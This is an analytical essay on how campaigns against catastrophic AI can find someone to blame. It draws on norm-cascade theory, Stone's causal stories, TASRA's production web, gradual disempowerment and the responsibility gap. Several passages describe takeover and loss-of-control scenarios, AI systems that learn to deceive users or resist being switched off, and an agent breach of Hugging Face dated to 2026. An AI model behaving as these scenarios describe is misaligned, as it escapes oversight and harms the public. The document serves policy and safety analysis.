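# Who Is to Blame for an AI Catastrophe: Diffuse Causes and the Search for a Culpable Actor in Norm Campaigns

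## Why norm campaigns look for someone to blame

A norm campaign is an organised effort to make people see a practice as wrong and then to restrict it. Campaigners against slavery and for women's right to vote, for example, usually had somebody to accuse, such as a slave trader or a parliament that kept women from the polls. Some people now want similar norms against building AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, but they have a harder time saying who the wrongdoer is.

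When a policeman tortures a prisoner by beating him in a cell, he causes the suffering intentionally and could stop. Anyone who hears about it knows whom to condemn and roughly what the rule ought to be. Now suppose that an AI disaster kills thousands of people. Five companies had trained systems of the kind involved, each hurrying because the others were. Two governments had paid for data centres and put off regulation, each for fear of falling behind the other. The systems interacted in a way that no engineer designed. The companies and governments all contributed to the disaster, but none of them wanted it.

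Political scientists who study norms think this difference matters a good deal to a campaign's chances, but that campaigners can partly make up for it.

### How a norm starts and spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The actors may be states, companies or people. A norm differs from a habit in that people think they ought to follow it, so anyone who breaks it meets disapproval or has to give reasons. For instance, the United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as evidence that a norm against mines already existed, since otherwise no explanation would have been needed. They therefore treat whether a norm exists as a separate question from whether states obey it.

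Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe a norm "life cycle" with three stages. In the first, emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that something widely accepted is wrong. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which states adopt it largely because other states have. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the matter. Women's suffrage went through the whole cycle. By 1930, some eighty years after the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, an early meeting for women's rights in the United States, twenty countries had adopted it, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. In the next twenty years some forty-eight more followed, including some without such pressure.

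Twenty states were about a third of those then in existence, and Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states have adopted them. It also matters which states adopt the norm, because some are "critical", meaning that their refusal would defeat its purpose. Britain and France were each critical to the first Geneva Convention. By that criterion, a limit on dangerous AI training would fall short if the United States and China both rejected it, however many other states signed.

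Blame matters at several points in this cycle. Norm entrepreneurs need language that names a wrong and dramatises it. Opponents of female genital mutilation, for example, made little headway while people called the practice "female circumcision". Campaigners also hold particular leaders personally responsible for the harm their actions cause. Finnemore and Sikkink's explanation of why this works is psychological. Publicity about the gap between a leader's words and deeds causes discomfort, which the leader can relieve by changing the policy. They admit that findings about individuals are difficult to apply to states. If they are right, though, campaigns need a particular person to blame, since a minister who sees no link between his own decisions and a harm will feel little discomfort. The rules that campaigners seek also need someone who can violate them. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that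 writing a norm into law helps it spread because the law settles what counts as a violation and lets states coordinate their disapproval.

### Keck and Sikkink on deliberate acts and short causal chains

The best-known explanation of why some issues suit campaigns better than others comes from Keck and Sikkink's *Activists beyond borders* (1998), a book about activist networks that work across national borders. It argues that these networks can campaign much more easily on a problem when people can trace it to the deliberate acts of identifiable individuals than when its cause is structural. A structural cause lies in how an economy or political system works, not in anyone's particular decision.

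Keck and Sikkink found that transnational advocacy networks had been most effective on two kinds of issue. One is bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially where a short and clear causal chain connects somebody's act to the injury. The other is legal equality of opportunity, as in the campaign for women's suffrage. Only one link connects a policeman to the prisoner he injures, but dozens connect an oil company's investment decision to a death in a flood, and at each of them somebody can blame the next person along. A discriminatory law is also a definite target, because the wrong is written in a statute that a legislature can repeal.

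Keck and Sikkink thought structural problems could still be campaigned on. In their view, much of campaigners' creativity goes into finding what they call intentionalist frames, which present part of a structural problem as the deliberate act of identifiable people. Infant deaths in poor countries have many causes, but campaigners could blame Nestlé for how it marketed baby formula. They could also turn disputes about development into charges against the World Bank over its lending.

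Climate campaigners have applied this method to a problem nearly as diffuse as AI risk. Sikkink (2023), in *How International Relations Theory on Norm Cascades Can Inform the Politics of Climate Change*, observes that people see climate change as so complex and structural that campaigners have struggled to target anyone. She recommends campaigns against fossil fuels because they treat fossil fuel companies as intentional actors whom activists can target. She contrasts this with the view of some climate-justice advocates that justice must wait for the end of capitalism. Whether or not capitalism is the better diagnosis, she doubts that a campaign against it could build a broad enough coalition.

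Sikkink writes that an intentional target is not enough, because the target must also be vulnerable, either materially or to moral criticism. Neither the fossil fuel companies nor the most powerful states resisting change have proved vulnerable. The companies fought back by sowing doubt about the science. Some expert organisations inside the climate movement also resisted, dismissing divestment and fossil fuel bans as a distraction from carbon pricing, which they considered the correct solution. An intentionalist frame focuses on one part of a problem, and people who understand the whole problem may well think campaigners have chosen the wrong part. Sikkink suggests beginning with government subsidies for fossil fuels, which identifiable officials approve.

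### How far to trust the claim

The evidence comes from campaigns that scholars chose to study, not a random sample, and campaigns that failed tend to leave fewer records. Sikkink is also an author of all three works (the book, the 1998 article that restates its claim, and the article on climate), so they are one line of argument rather than three independent confirmations.

Finnemore and Sikkink use the claim to explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, which many of the same people organised, never reached a tipping point. This explanation is less convincing than it looks, because temperance campaigners also had plenty of villains, including brewers and saloon keepers, and talked constantly about drunken men who beat their wives. Someone who knew this but not the outcome might well have predicted that temperance would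 succeed. Smoking and drinking provide better evidence. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against both grew stronger once people learned about second-hand smoke and fetal alcohol syndrome. The products had not changed, but people now knew that they harmed innocent victims. However, Finnemore and Sikkink offer this only as something the theory might explain.

Some scholars reject the approach altogether. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons. He argues that these weapons are no more terrible than others that armies use freely, so their intrinsic features cannot explain why they alone became taboo. He thinks it helped that people associated them with poison, which was already forbidden. Campaigners have to build such connections, and may be able to do so even for unpromising issues. Price's later work fits Keck and Sikkink's account somewhat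 better, since he found that graphic pictures of injured bodies helped mobilise the campaign against land mines.

Some norms have also spread without much of a villain. Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found the Red Cross, worked with his colleagues to persuade commanders that sparing the wounded and medical staff was compatible with winning wars. He did not need to denounce any general. Sikkink's list of norm changes includes wearing seat belts, as well as two changes that, in her view, eased what people had seen as threats to human existence. One is the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The other is the spread of norms about women's empowerment, which led many women to imagine alternatives to having large families and so made the feared "population bomb" less threatening. Family size could change without anyone being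 guilty of anything. The nuclear norm applied to an act that a leader might commit in future, so everyone knew in advance who the culprit would be.

Keck and Sikkink's claim is therefore best read as describing what helps campaigns succeed. Finnemore and Sikkink conceded in 1998 that scholars had no theoretical account of why norms reach a tipping point and could not predict when they would. Sikkink wrote in 2023 that norm theorists still lacked a fully persuasive explanation of when cascades occur. A campaign with a clear perpetrator probably has better odds than one without, but nobody has measured how much better.

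### Four kinds of causal story

Campaigners argue for one account of who caused a problem over others. The political scientist Deborah Stone called these accounts causal stories in a 1989 article, *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, reprinted as Stone (2022). A causal story tells people what caused a problem and who, if anyone, is responsible for it. Stone distinguished four kinds, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* illustrates them.

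An intentional story concerns people who knowingly caused harm, such as cigarette manufacturers who kept selling tobacco after they had evidence that it was harmful. An inadvertent story concerns the unintended results of a well-meant policy. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 aimed to close achievement gaps between American schoolchildren, but it also led teachers to teach to the test and neglect art, history and music. In a mechanical story, the cause has no will of its own and does what humans designed, programmed or trained it to do. This category includes officials who apply a rule without using their judgement. The textbook's example of mechanical error is Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018. A person made the mistake, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it. An accidental story is about fate, as with a hurricane, and nobody is at fault.

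In the Hawaii case, the choice of story can shift blame, because a flaw in the system draws attention away from the person at the keyboard and towards whoever built or bought it. The tobacco case shows that the kind of story can change even when the product and the injury stay the same. A manufacturer that sold cigarettes before anyone knew of the danger belongs in an inadvertent story, but once it has the evidence and keeps selling, its conduct fits an intentional one. Much campaigning consists of trying to establish when somebody knew.

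A disaster that arises from competition among many developers, or from systems that interact in unplanned ways, fits none of the four kinds well. People chose to build the systems, so the disaster was not a natural event like a hurricane. No single policy went wrong, and the machines did not do what anyone had designed them to do. Because such a cause has no single point of control, it is politically close to an accident. Listeners may accept the explanation and still not know whom to be angry with or what to demand.

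### Blame, accountability and liability

People use "responsible" in several senses, and someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. Suppose a lorry's brakes fail on a hill and it kills a pedestrian. The driver caused the death in the sense that he was driving, but he had no way of knowing about the brakes. The owner had skipped the last two services to save money, and most people would blame her, meaning they would morally condemn her for a wrong. Accountability is her obligation to explain herself to a body, such as a safety inspectorate, that can judge her and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for the harm. In some legal systems she would be liable even if she had kept up every service, because the law puts the risk on whoever runs the lorry. Responsibility can also mean a duty to prevent future harm, in this case by fixing all the other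 lorries with the same brakes. That duty may fall on a manufacturer or ministry that did nothing wrong.

A government can accept a forward-looking duty to prevent an AI disaster without admitting fault, and a legislature can make companies liable without first deciding that they acted immorally. Keck and Sikkink's claim is mainly about blame. A campaign without a wrongdoer can still ask for accountability, liability or prevention, but it loses the anger that a wrongdoer attracts.

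### What makes someone a perpetrator

A perpetrator, as the word is used here, is an actor that people can identify, that contributed to the harm, that knew or should have known of the danger, and that could have done otherwise. The policeman in the cell meets all four conditions, but it is harder to say whether any one of the five companies does.

| Test | The policeman | One of the five companies |
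| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiable | Yes | Yes |
| Contributed to the harm | Yes, directly | Yes, but its share is open to dispute |
| Knew or should have known | Yes | Depends on what its staff had found and what others had published |
| Could have done otherwise | Yes | It could have held back, but will answer that a rival would have gone ahead |

The right-hand column reflects two difficulties that philosophers have long discussed. In the problem of many hands, so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. The responsibility gap is the claim that a machine can cause harm for which no human can fairly be blamed.

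The tests are less demanding than Keck and Sikkink's ideal case. An actor can meet them without having wanted or foreseen the harm, as long as it should have foreseen it. A careless company can therefore be a perpetrator but still make a poor villain, because an intentionalist frame depends on a deliberate act. Campaigners who want that frame have to look further back in the causal chain for a deliberate decision, such as releasing a system against the advice of the company's own engineers.

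## Who causes the harm in AI catastrophe stories

Researchers who worry about AI disasters often explain the danger with stories about how one might happen. Most of these stories are invented, so they are poor evidence of how likely a disaster is. They are better evidence of whom a campaign could blame and for what, since campaigners can only accuse people of things those people do in the story. Some stories contain an obvious wrongdoer, while others were written to show that a catastrophe would not need one.

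### Sorting disasters by who made the AI

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy and analysis of "societal-scale" risks from AI, sorts AI disasters by accountability. Critch and Russell, computer scientists at Berkeley, use "accountable" loosely to mean chiefly responsible, and "societal-scale" to describe harm to a whole society, up to and including human extinction. They took their method from safety engineers, who start from a failure they want to avoid and divide up the ways it could happen, one question at a time, until they have covered them all. Critch and Russell start from a societal-scale harm and ask up to five questions about the people who created the AI.

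1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the case is one of *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, the harm was *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it was *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, the case is one of *willful indifference*.
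5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates *state weaponization* from *criminal weaponization*.

After the first question, the creators' behaviour gets worse with each category on the list. For "bigger than expected", Critch and Russell imagine a social media company that generates artificial hate speech to train a filter. The text leaks, and people who want to stir up hatred use it. For "worse than expected", they imagine an email assistant that learns from whether users send the replies it drafts. Users send more of them when the assistant makes them nervous about giving offence, so it gives them more reasons to be nervous, and over some years much of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. Both companies are identifiable and both contributed to the harm, though people could argue about whether either should have foreseen it.

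The story for willful indifference leaves much less to argue about. A company called X-corp uses an automated system to test changes to its product, and the system finds that it can gain users by causing them problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, but the auditors cannot understand the system and find no fault. X-corp meets all four tests for a perpetrator from the previous section, but only readers of the story know this. A real public would need to see what the employees had written.

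An AI company might have trouble staying out of this category. A few weeks before Critch and Russell published their paper, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An executive who signed it would find it hard to claim he had not expected a substantial risk. He could still argue that he was worried about other companies' systems and thought his own were safe.

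The questions are about an AI's creators, which leaves some cases unclear. If a terrorist uses a company's model to design a weapon, the company created the AI but only the terrorist intended the harm, and a campaign could accuse either. The category of diffusion of responsibility covers cases where nobody can attribute the harm to any one group's technology. If five companies are racing and one company's system causes the disaster, the case does not count, because a unified group created that system. Critch and Russell describe the category partly as a hedge in case their other five missed something.

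### The production web

Critch and Russell's longest story is about diffusion of responsibility. It begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. One could blame the researchers, but they published a general method and did not decide how others would use it. Several competing companies turn the algorithm into "management assistants", software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. The software does what customers want. If one vendor had held back, the others would still have sold it, so it is hard to say that any one of them made the difference.

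Managers then find that the software can manage their staff directly, and some firms replace even their chief executives. One company builds a version that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than a person. Identifiable people are making these choices deliberately, but the choices have few victims. Goods become cheaper, the average quality of life improves in almost every country, and most workers who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, sometimes enough to retire on. A campaigner who denounced the managers would be objecting to changes that most people liked.

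Companies that insist on keeping human workers cannot match their automated competitors' prices, and eventually almost every company has either failed or become fully automated. The owners can then use the replacement excuse, that holding back would have changed nothing because a rival would have done the same.

In Critch and Russell's story of the "production web", automated companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and together they can make everything they need without outside input. Each company pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The software learned these goals by imitating human business leaders who were only running their firms, and no programmer specified those goals.

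Then the companies begin to do harm. Political leaders in the more conservative jurisdictions try to find out how the companies produce so much so cheaply, but few records are readable by humans, and auditors learn little. The companies' own board members cannot tell whether the machines are serving people or merely appeasing them. While officials and directors could still have intervened, they did not know enough to do so. By the time everyone is certain of the harm, nobody can stop the companies, because their facilities are well protected and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run short. In the best ending, people shut the companies down and then live through decades of economic dislocation. In the worst, they go to war with the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

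At each step the people who might be guilty lack either the knowledge or the power to act. Critch and Russell conclude that there may be "no single accountable party or institution" to blame for such a harm. But their story lacks culprits partly because of details they chose when writing it. If one vendor's engineers had found in testing that the assistant hid information from auditors, and the vendor had sold it anyway, that vendor would be another X-corp. Even without that change, a board that hands a company over to software nobody can audit has taken a risk it could have recognised, and it "should have known" even if it did not.

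Governments also share some of the blame. Critch and Russell point out that regulation fell short in their story. They recommend that companies file auditable reports on their use of computing power and that some institution monitor how automated companies interact across the world economy. A government that had considered and rejected such proposals would be much easier to blame than the bewildered officials in the story.

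They also compare a future AI industry to the fossil fuel and tobacco industries, which people built and then found very hard to regulate. The comparison makes it easier to imagine a whole industry as a threat. It also weakens the idea that no one in particular is to blame for such a threat, because they attribute part of the difficulty to oil companies interfering with their regulators. Such interference is a deliberate act by an identifiable company, which makes it quite a good subject for a campaign.

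A shorter story of theirs, also about diffusion of responsibility, is less awkward for campaigners. Scientists release a free algorithm that predicts facts about people from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, some of them steal to get by, and the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. The arrests then make the predictions worse. Nobody designed this cycle, but its victims are specific people, and a legislature could ban one of its causes, the screening of job applicants by predicted arrest. That practice resembles the discriminatory laws that Keck and Sikkink found to be good subjects for campaigns. A diffuse harm with no main culprit can therefore still include an act that people will condemn.

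### The flash crash of 2010

Critch and Russell give one real example of diffuse harm. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms belonging to many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage.

The crash is good evidence that automated systems from different firms can together cause a large harm that no firm wanted, but weaker evidence that such a harm leaves nobody to blame. In 2015 the US authorities charged a trader in London, Navinder Singh Sarao, with "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. They said that his orders had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Sarao had broken a rule, but he was not obviously the main cause of the crash. People still dispute how much difference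 he made, and the market could hardly have fallen so far if other firms' programs had not reacted as they did.

After an AI disaster with many causes, investigators might well name a single offender. The public would have somebody to condemn, but if he contributed little to the disaster, punishing him would leave the systems that did most of the damage unchanged. A campaign built around him could win without preventing the next disaster.

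### Accidents, misuse and structure

Four years before *TASRA*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that analysts were dividing AI risks into only two kinds, misuse and accidents. In misuse, somebody uses AI unethically, for example by attaching explosives to a self-guiding drone. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In both cases, analysts tend to look at the last step before the harm and ask how one person could have acted differently, for example if a terrorist had had less access to the technology or an engineer had been more careful.

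Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look at structure as well, meaning the environment and incentives in which people make their decisions. They assume that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, which worked as their builders had intended. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, and so helped cause a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons.

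A catastrophe with a structural cause can still have an identifiable perpetrator. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe how AI could make nuclear war more likely by helping states track each other's missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its ability to strike back would face pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Everyone would still know which leader had launched first.

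Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar but smaller case, in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also anxious to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to argue that better engineering is not enough if the incentives stay the same. Their focus on incentives also adds people to accuse, where a faulty machine alone offers none, because it brings in the engineers who disabled the brake and the executive whose plans had worried them.

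A race accident between AI companies would probably look much like this. Suppose a company cuts its safety tests from three months to two weeks because a rival is about to release a similar model, and its own model then causes a disaster. The race explains why the company cut the tests, but people still made and approved that decision. Competition does not always make products more dangerous. Car makers, for example, advertise safety because their customers will pay for it. But most victims of an AI disaster would never have bought anything from the company, so its customers would give it much less reason to be careful.

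States can use the same explanation, sometimes before any harm occurs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought that the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from them. A rival government could say the same, so after a disaster each could blame the other and be partly right.

The word used to describe a risk can also affect who gets blamed. In a comment on a forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounded much more like a claim that no particular person or organisation had been in the wrong. This is one researcher's impression, but if others share it, campaigners who describe AI risk as structural may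 be excusing the companies they want to restrain. The term need not excuse anyone, since structural risk is a loose category that overlaps with both misuse and accident, as another post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, notes.

### Losing control of one system, or of everything slowly

In the best-known kind of AI catastrophe story, one developer loses control of one system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a superintelligent system cooperates at first and then suddenly takes over. Because the system carries out the takeover and nobody ordered it, the company could present itself as a victim.

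Such behaviour would usually have a history, however. Critch and Russell explain how an AI system trained purely for user approval could learn to deceive people, since tricking users can be an easy way to get approval. A system trained for engagement might learn to create new problems so that people need it more, and it would have an incentive to stop anyone from switching it off. People chose those rewards, and other people decided to run the system. Whether they are to blame depends mostly on what they knew. The evidence against a company would be damning if it went ahead after tests had caught the model deceiving its developers, or after an earlier escape, even one with limited consequences such as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

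Warnings from outside the company make a developer's culpability harder to judge. Amadori and colleagues identify a school of thought centred on the claim that nobody is on course to learn how to control superintelligence before somebody builds it. A developer who accepts this claim and builds it anyway looks reckless, but one who has considered the claim and honestly rejects it has some defence, although the victims may not accept it.

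Amadori and colleagues contrast sudden takeover with stories in which people cede control gradually, as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social roles. The best-known version is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's labour and cooperation. If AI supplies both, ordinary people lose much of their influence, and this could happen without any AI system suddenly turning against its makers.

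The production web is roughly this argument confined to the economy. In the wider version it is even harder to find someone to blame, because millions of employers, officials and customers make the choices that matter, most of them for decent reasons. A hospital that uses an AI system to read scans may be doing the best thing for its patients. Many of the people giving up control would also eventually be harmed by losing it, so a campaign that blamed them would be attacking the public it wanted to recruit. It would do better to object to particular decisions, such as a ministry abolishing human review of benefit claims.

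### What a count of published risks can show

All these stories come from authors with a point to make, so it would help to know how common each kind is. The nearest thing to a count is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks compiled from other people's lists and classifications. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,725 risks from 74 documents. These figures match the fourth version, which *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025) announced in December 2025. In June 2026 the project's web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Repository), still listed 74 documents.

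Slattery and colleagues could classify 1,480 of the risks by cause. They attributed 42 per cent to a decision or action by an AI system and 38 per cent to one by humans. The other 21 per cent came from people and AI interacting or had no clear cause (figures are rounded). They classed 35 per cent of the risks as intentional, 35 per cent as unintentional, and the rest as unclear.

A third of AI risks are classed as intentional, but they do not all involve a villain. A risk counts as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing some goal. That could include side effects that a company foresaw and tolerated, and the one pursuing the goal may be an AI system. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives a more useful breakdown by actor and intent for an earlier edition with 1,612 risks. Its figures add up to about 23 per cent of risks involving humans acting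 intentionally, mostly after the system's release, and another 21 per cent or so involving an AI system and an unintended result. So fewer than a quarter of the listed risks come close to the deliberate human act that Keck and Sikkink thought easiest to campaign on.

Even that figure only describes how people who write lists of risks explain them. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. A risk can also be counted many times if many documents list it. Rare entries may therefore still be important. In the earlier edition, competition between developers or states made up only 1 per cent of risks, although 21 per cent of documents mentioned it. One reason may be that authors tend to list harms, whereas a race makes many different harms more likely.

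The coding also hides diffuse causes. Slattery and colleagues recorded causes as each source presented them and sorted them into human, AI or other. They appear to have coded every risk in *TASRA* as human or AI, although the paper's first category is diffusion of responsibility. Someone searching the database for harms without a responsible party could easily miss *TASRA*, one of the best-known discussions of them.

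### Five stories compared

The table applies the four tests for a perpetrator, and Stone's four kinds of causal story, to the main types of catastrophe. The entries are judgements about a typical version of each type, and a single added fact, such as a suppressed test result, could change them. Deliberate misuse has a traditional culprit, though campaigners may not be able to find them. A rogue system or a race accident involves an identifiable company, and people will argue about what it knew and whether it had a real choice. Interacting systems and slow loss of control are the only types that lack a perpetrator from the start.

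| Story | Identifiable? | Contributed? | Knew or should have known? | Could have done otherwise? | Stone's category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate misuse | Yes, unless the attackers stay hidden | Yes, directly | Yes | Yes | Intentional |
| One lab's rogue system | Yes, the lab | Yes, it trained and ran the system | Depends on its tests and on outside warnings | Yes, by delaying or not running it | Inadvertent, or intentional if the lab ignored clear evidence |
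| Race accident | Yes, the lab whose system failed | Yes; its rivals added pressure | Probably, if it cut its own tests | Yes, but it will say that a rival would have gone ahead | Inadvertent, or intentional if it knew the danger |
| Interacting systems of many firms | Each firm is, but none stands out | Each a little, perhaps none decisively | Hard to show without earlier warnings | Yes, but one firm's restraint might not have prevented the harm | No good fit; politically closest to accidental |
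| Slow loss of human control | Only as broad groups, such as employers | Through millions of small choices | Mostly too late | Early on, but only by acting together | No good fit; a mixture of inadvertent and accidental |

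## Whether each of many contributors can be blamed

People who contribute to an AI disaster will have excuses. An engineer can say that she wrote only a small part of the system. Her company can say that nobody could have predicted what the system would do, or that a rival would have built the same thing a few months later. Philosophers have long studied excuses like these, mostly in cases of oil spills, wars and bureaucracies. The excuses are weaker than they sound, but in some circumstances the one about rivals may be a good reason for a company to keep building.

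### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), an article about governments. People usually respond to the problem by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everyone together, and Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He later observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that a leader who "takes responsibility" for a failure usually suffers little for it, and that the gesture often ends the search for whoever made the mistakes. Blaming only the organisation treats a clerk who objected and the manager who overruled him as equally guilty.

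Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, prefers to examine people one at a time, asking whether each person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. His main example is BP's drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Perhaps nobody counts as the cause of all the environmental damage, but it is easier to find people who caused something narrower, such as the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. An executive also cannot plead ignorance merely because she did not foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure. According to Thompson, it is enough that she should have known such mistakes were likely when crews had strong incentives to finish quickly.

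An AI executive who cuts safety testing to keep up with a rival is in much the same position. He may not have known which test would have caught the fault, but he knew that companies run tests to catch faults.

Thompson admits that even after investigators use this method to give everyone a fair share of the blame, the shares may add up to much less than the disaster. An inspector who signed a form without reading it did something wrong, but not something as bad as eleven deaths. Campaigners who want a villain whose wrongdoing matches the harm will often fail to find one, even when many people behaved badly.

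Thompson still thinks that investigators should name people. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individual, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks that this weakened its recommendations. The commission's best-known finding was a "failure of imagination", which gave reformers little idea of whose job to change. He recommends using an inquiry to separate individual mistakes from organisational defects, and then appointing particular people to watch for such defects and propose repairs. He acknowledges the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved. But if those appointed neglect this duty, it will be clear whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many others contribute to it.

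A campaign that now lacks a culprit could demand a similar overseer for AI, who could then be blamed if a catastrophe happened. Thompson's cases mostly involve organisations that some authority could reorganise, but five rival AI companies have no common board, so a government or an international body would have to appoint the overseer.

### Many hands in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea of many hands to computers, describing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable "bugs", the temptation to blame the computer, and software companies' practice of owning a product while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the four barriers for machine learning, in which systems learn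 from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

They think that machine learning has raised most of the barriers. One team may define the task and choose the data, while others select a type of model, train many versions, pick the best and watch how it performs in use. Often they start from a model that another company has already trained, which was also the work of many people. Errors are also easier to excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94 per cent of the time. When it misses a tumour, they can say they expected some mistakes. If it then does far worse than 94 per cent, they can call that a bug instead of admitting that they tested it badly.

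Cooper and colleagues call tracing a harm back through such a system an "addressable technical challenge". They also repeat Nissenbaum's comparison between blaming a computer and blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet caused the death, but it had no intentions.

Companies now also buy many parts of their AI products from one another. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe supply chains that link cloud providers, data sellers, model developers, intermediaries and the firms that sell to users. They list "dispersed responsibility" as one way these chains lead to harm. They argue that people made the chains and can redesign them. But because the chains look as though they grew by themselves, people assume that nobody in them has much responsibility, which suits the most powerful firms.

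They also point out that a handful of well-resourced organisations dominate the development of the most advanced models. Thousands of people may contribute to an AI disaster, but very few can decide whether a company trains a more dangerous model next year, so those few are the natural people to question first.

### The responsibility gap

Thompson's method assumes that somebody had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that there may be no such person when the machine involved can learn.

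Matthias argues that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and to have a choice. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what to expect. If she follows the manual, she is responsible for the results, unless the machine behaves differently from what the manual describes, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. A learning machine, however, changes its own rules while it works. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator did nothing unusual, the manufacturer's program was sound, and nobody could have predicted what the lift would learn. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed for what it did.

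Society must then either stop using such machines or accept the gap, and Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop. Campaigners against the most dangerous AI systems want society to stop. If they are right that people could refrain from building these systems, whoever decides to build one can be blamed for that choice, even if the system's later behaviour surprises them. Matthias allows something close to this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer alternative.

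Blame for a catastrophe depends mainly on whether the developer had good reason to expect serious danger, even if it could not predict the exact harm. Suppose a man keeps a tiger in his flat. He cannot predict which neighbour it will attack, or when, but this does not excuse him, because the tiger's unpredictability is the reason he should not have kept it. The responsibility gap is therefore widest where a developer had no good reason to expect serious danger, and it narrows as warnings accumulate. An honest developer who tested carefully but was unlucky may still not be to blame.

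Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues against Matthias that technology creates no responsibility gap, because ordinary moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover the new machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that there are gaps but reject Matthias's fatalism. They also point out that large bureaucracies and companies could leave nobody to blame long before machines began to learn.

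They distinguish four gaps. A *culpability gap* opens when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A *moral accountability gap* opens when people cannot explain their own decisions to those affected, as when a doctor cannot say why a program produced a diagnosis. A *public accountability gap* opens when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a contractor's software made it. An *active responsibility gap* opens when the people who design or use AI are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Only the culpability gap directly leaves a campaign without a wrongdoer. A campaign could still press companies and governments to close the others, for example by asking them not to use systems whose decisions they cannot explain.

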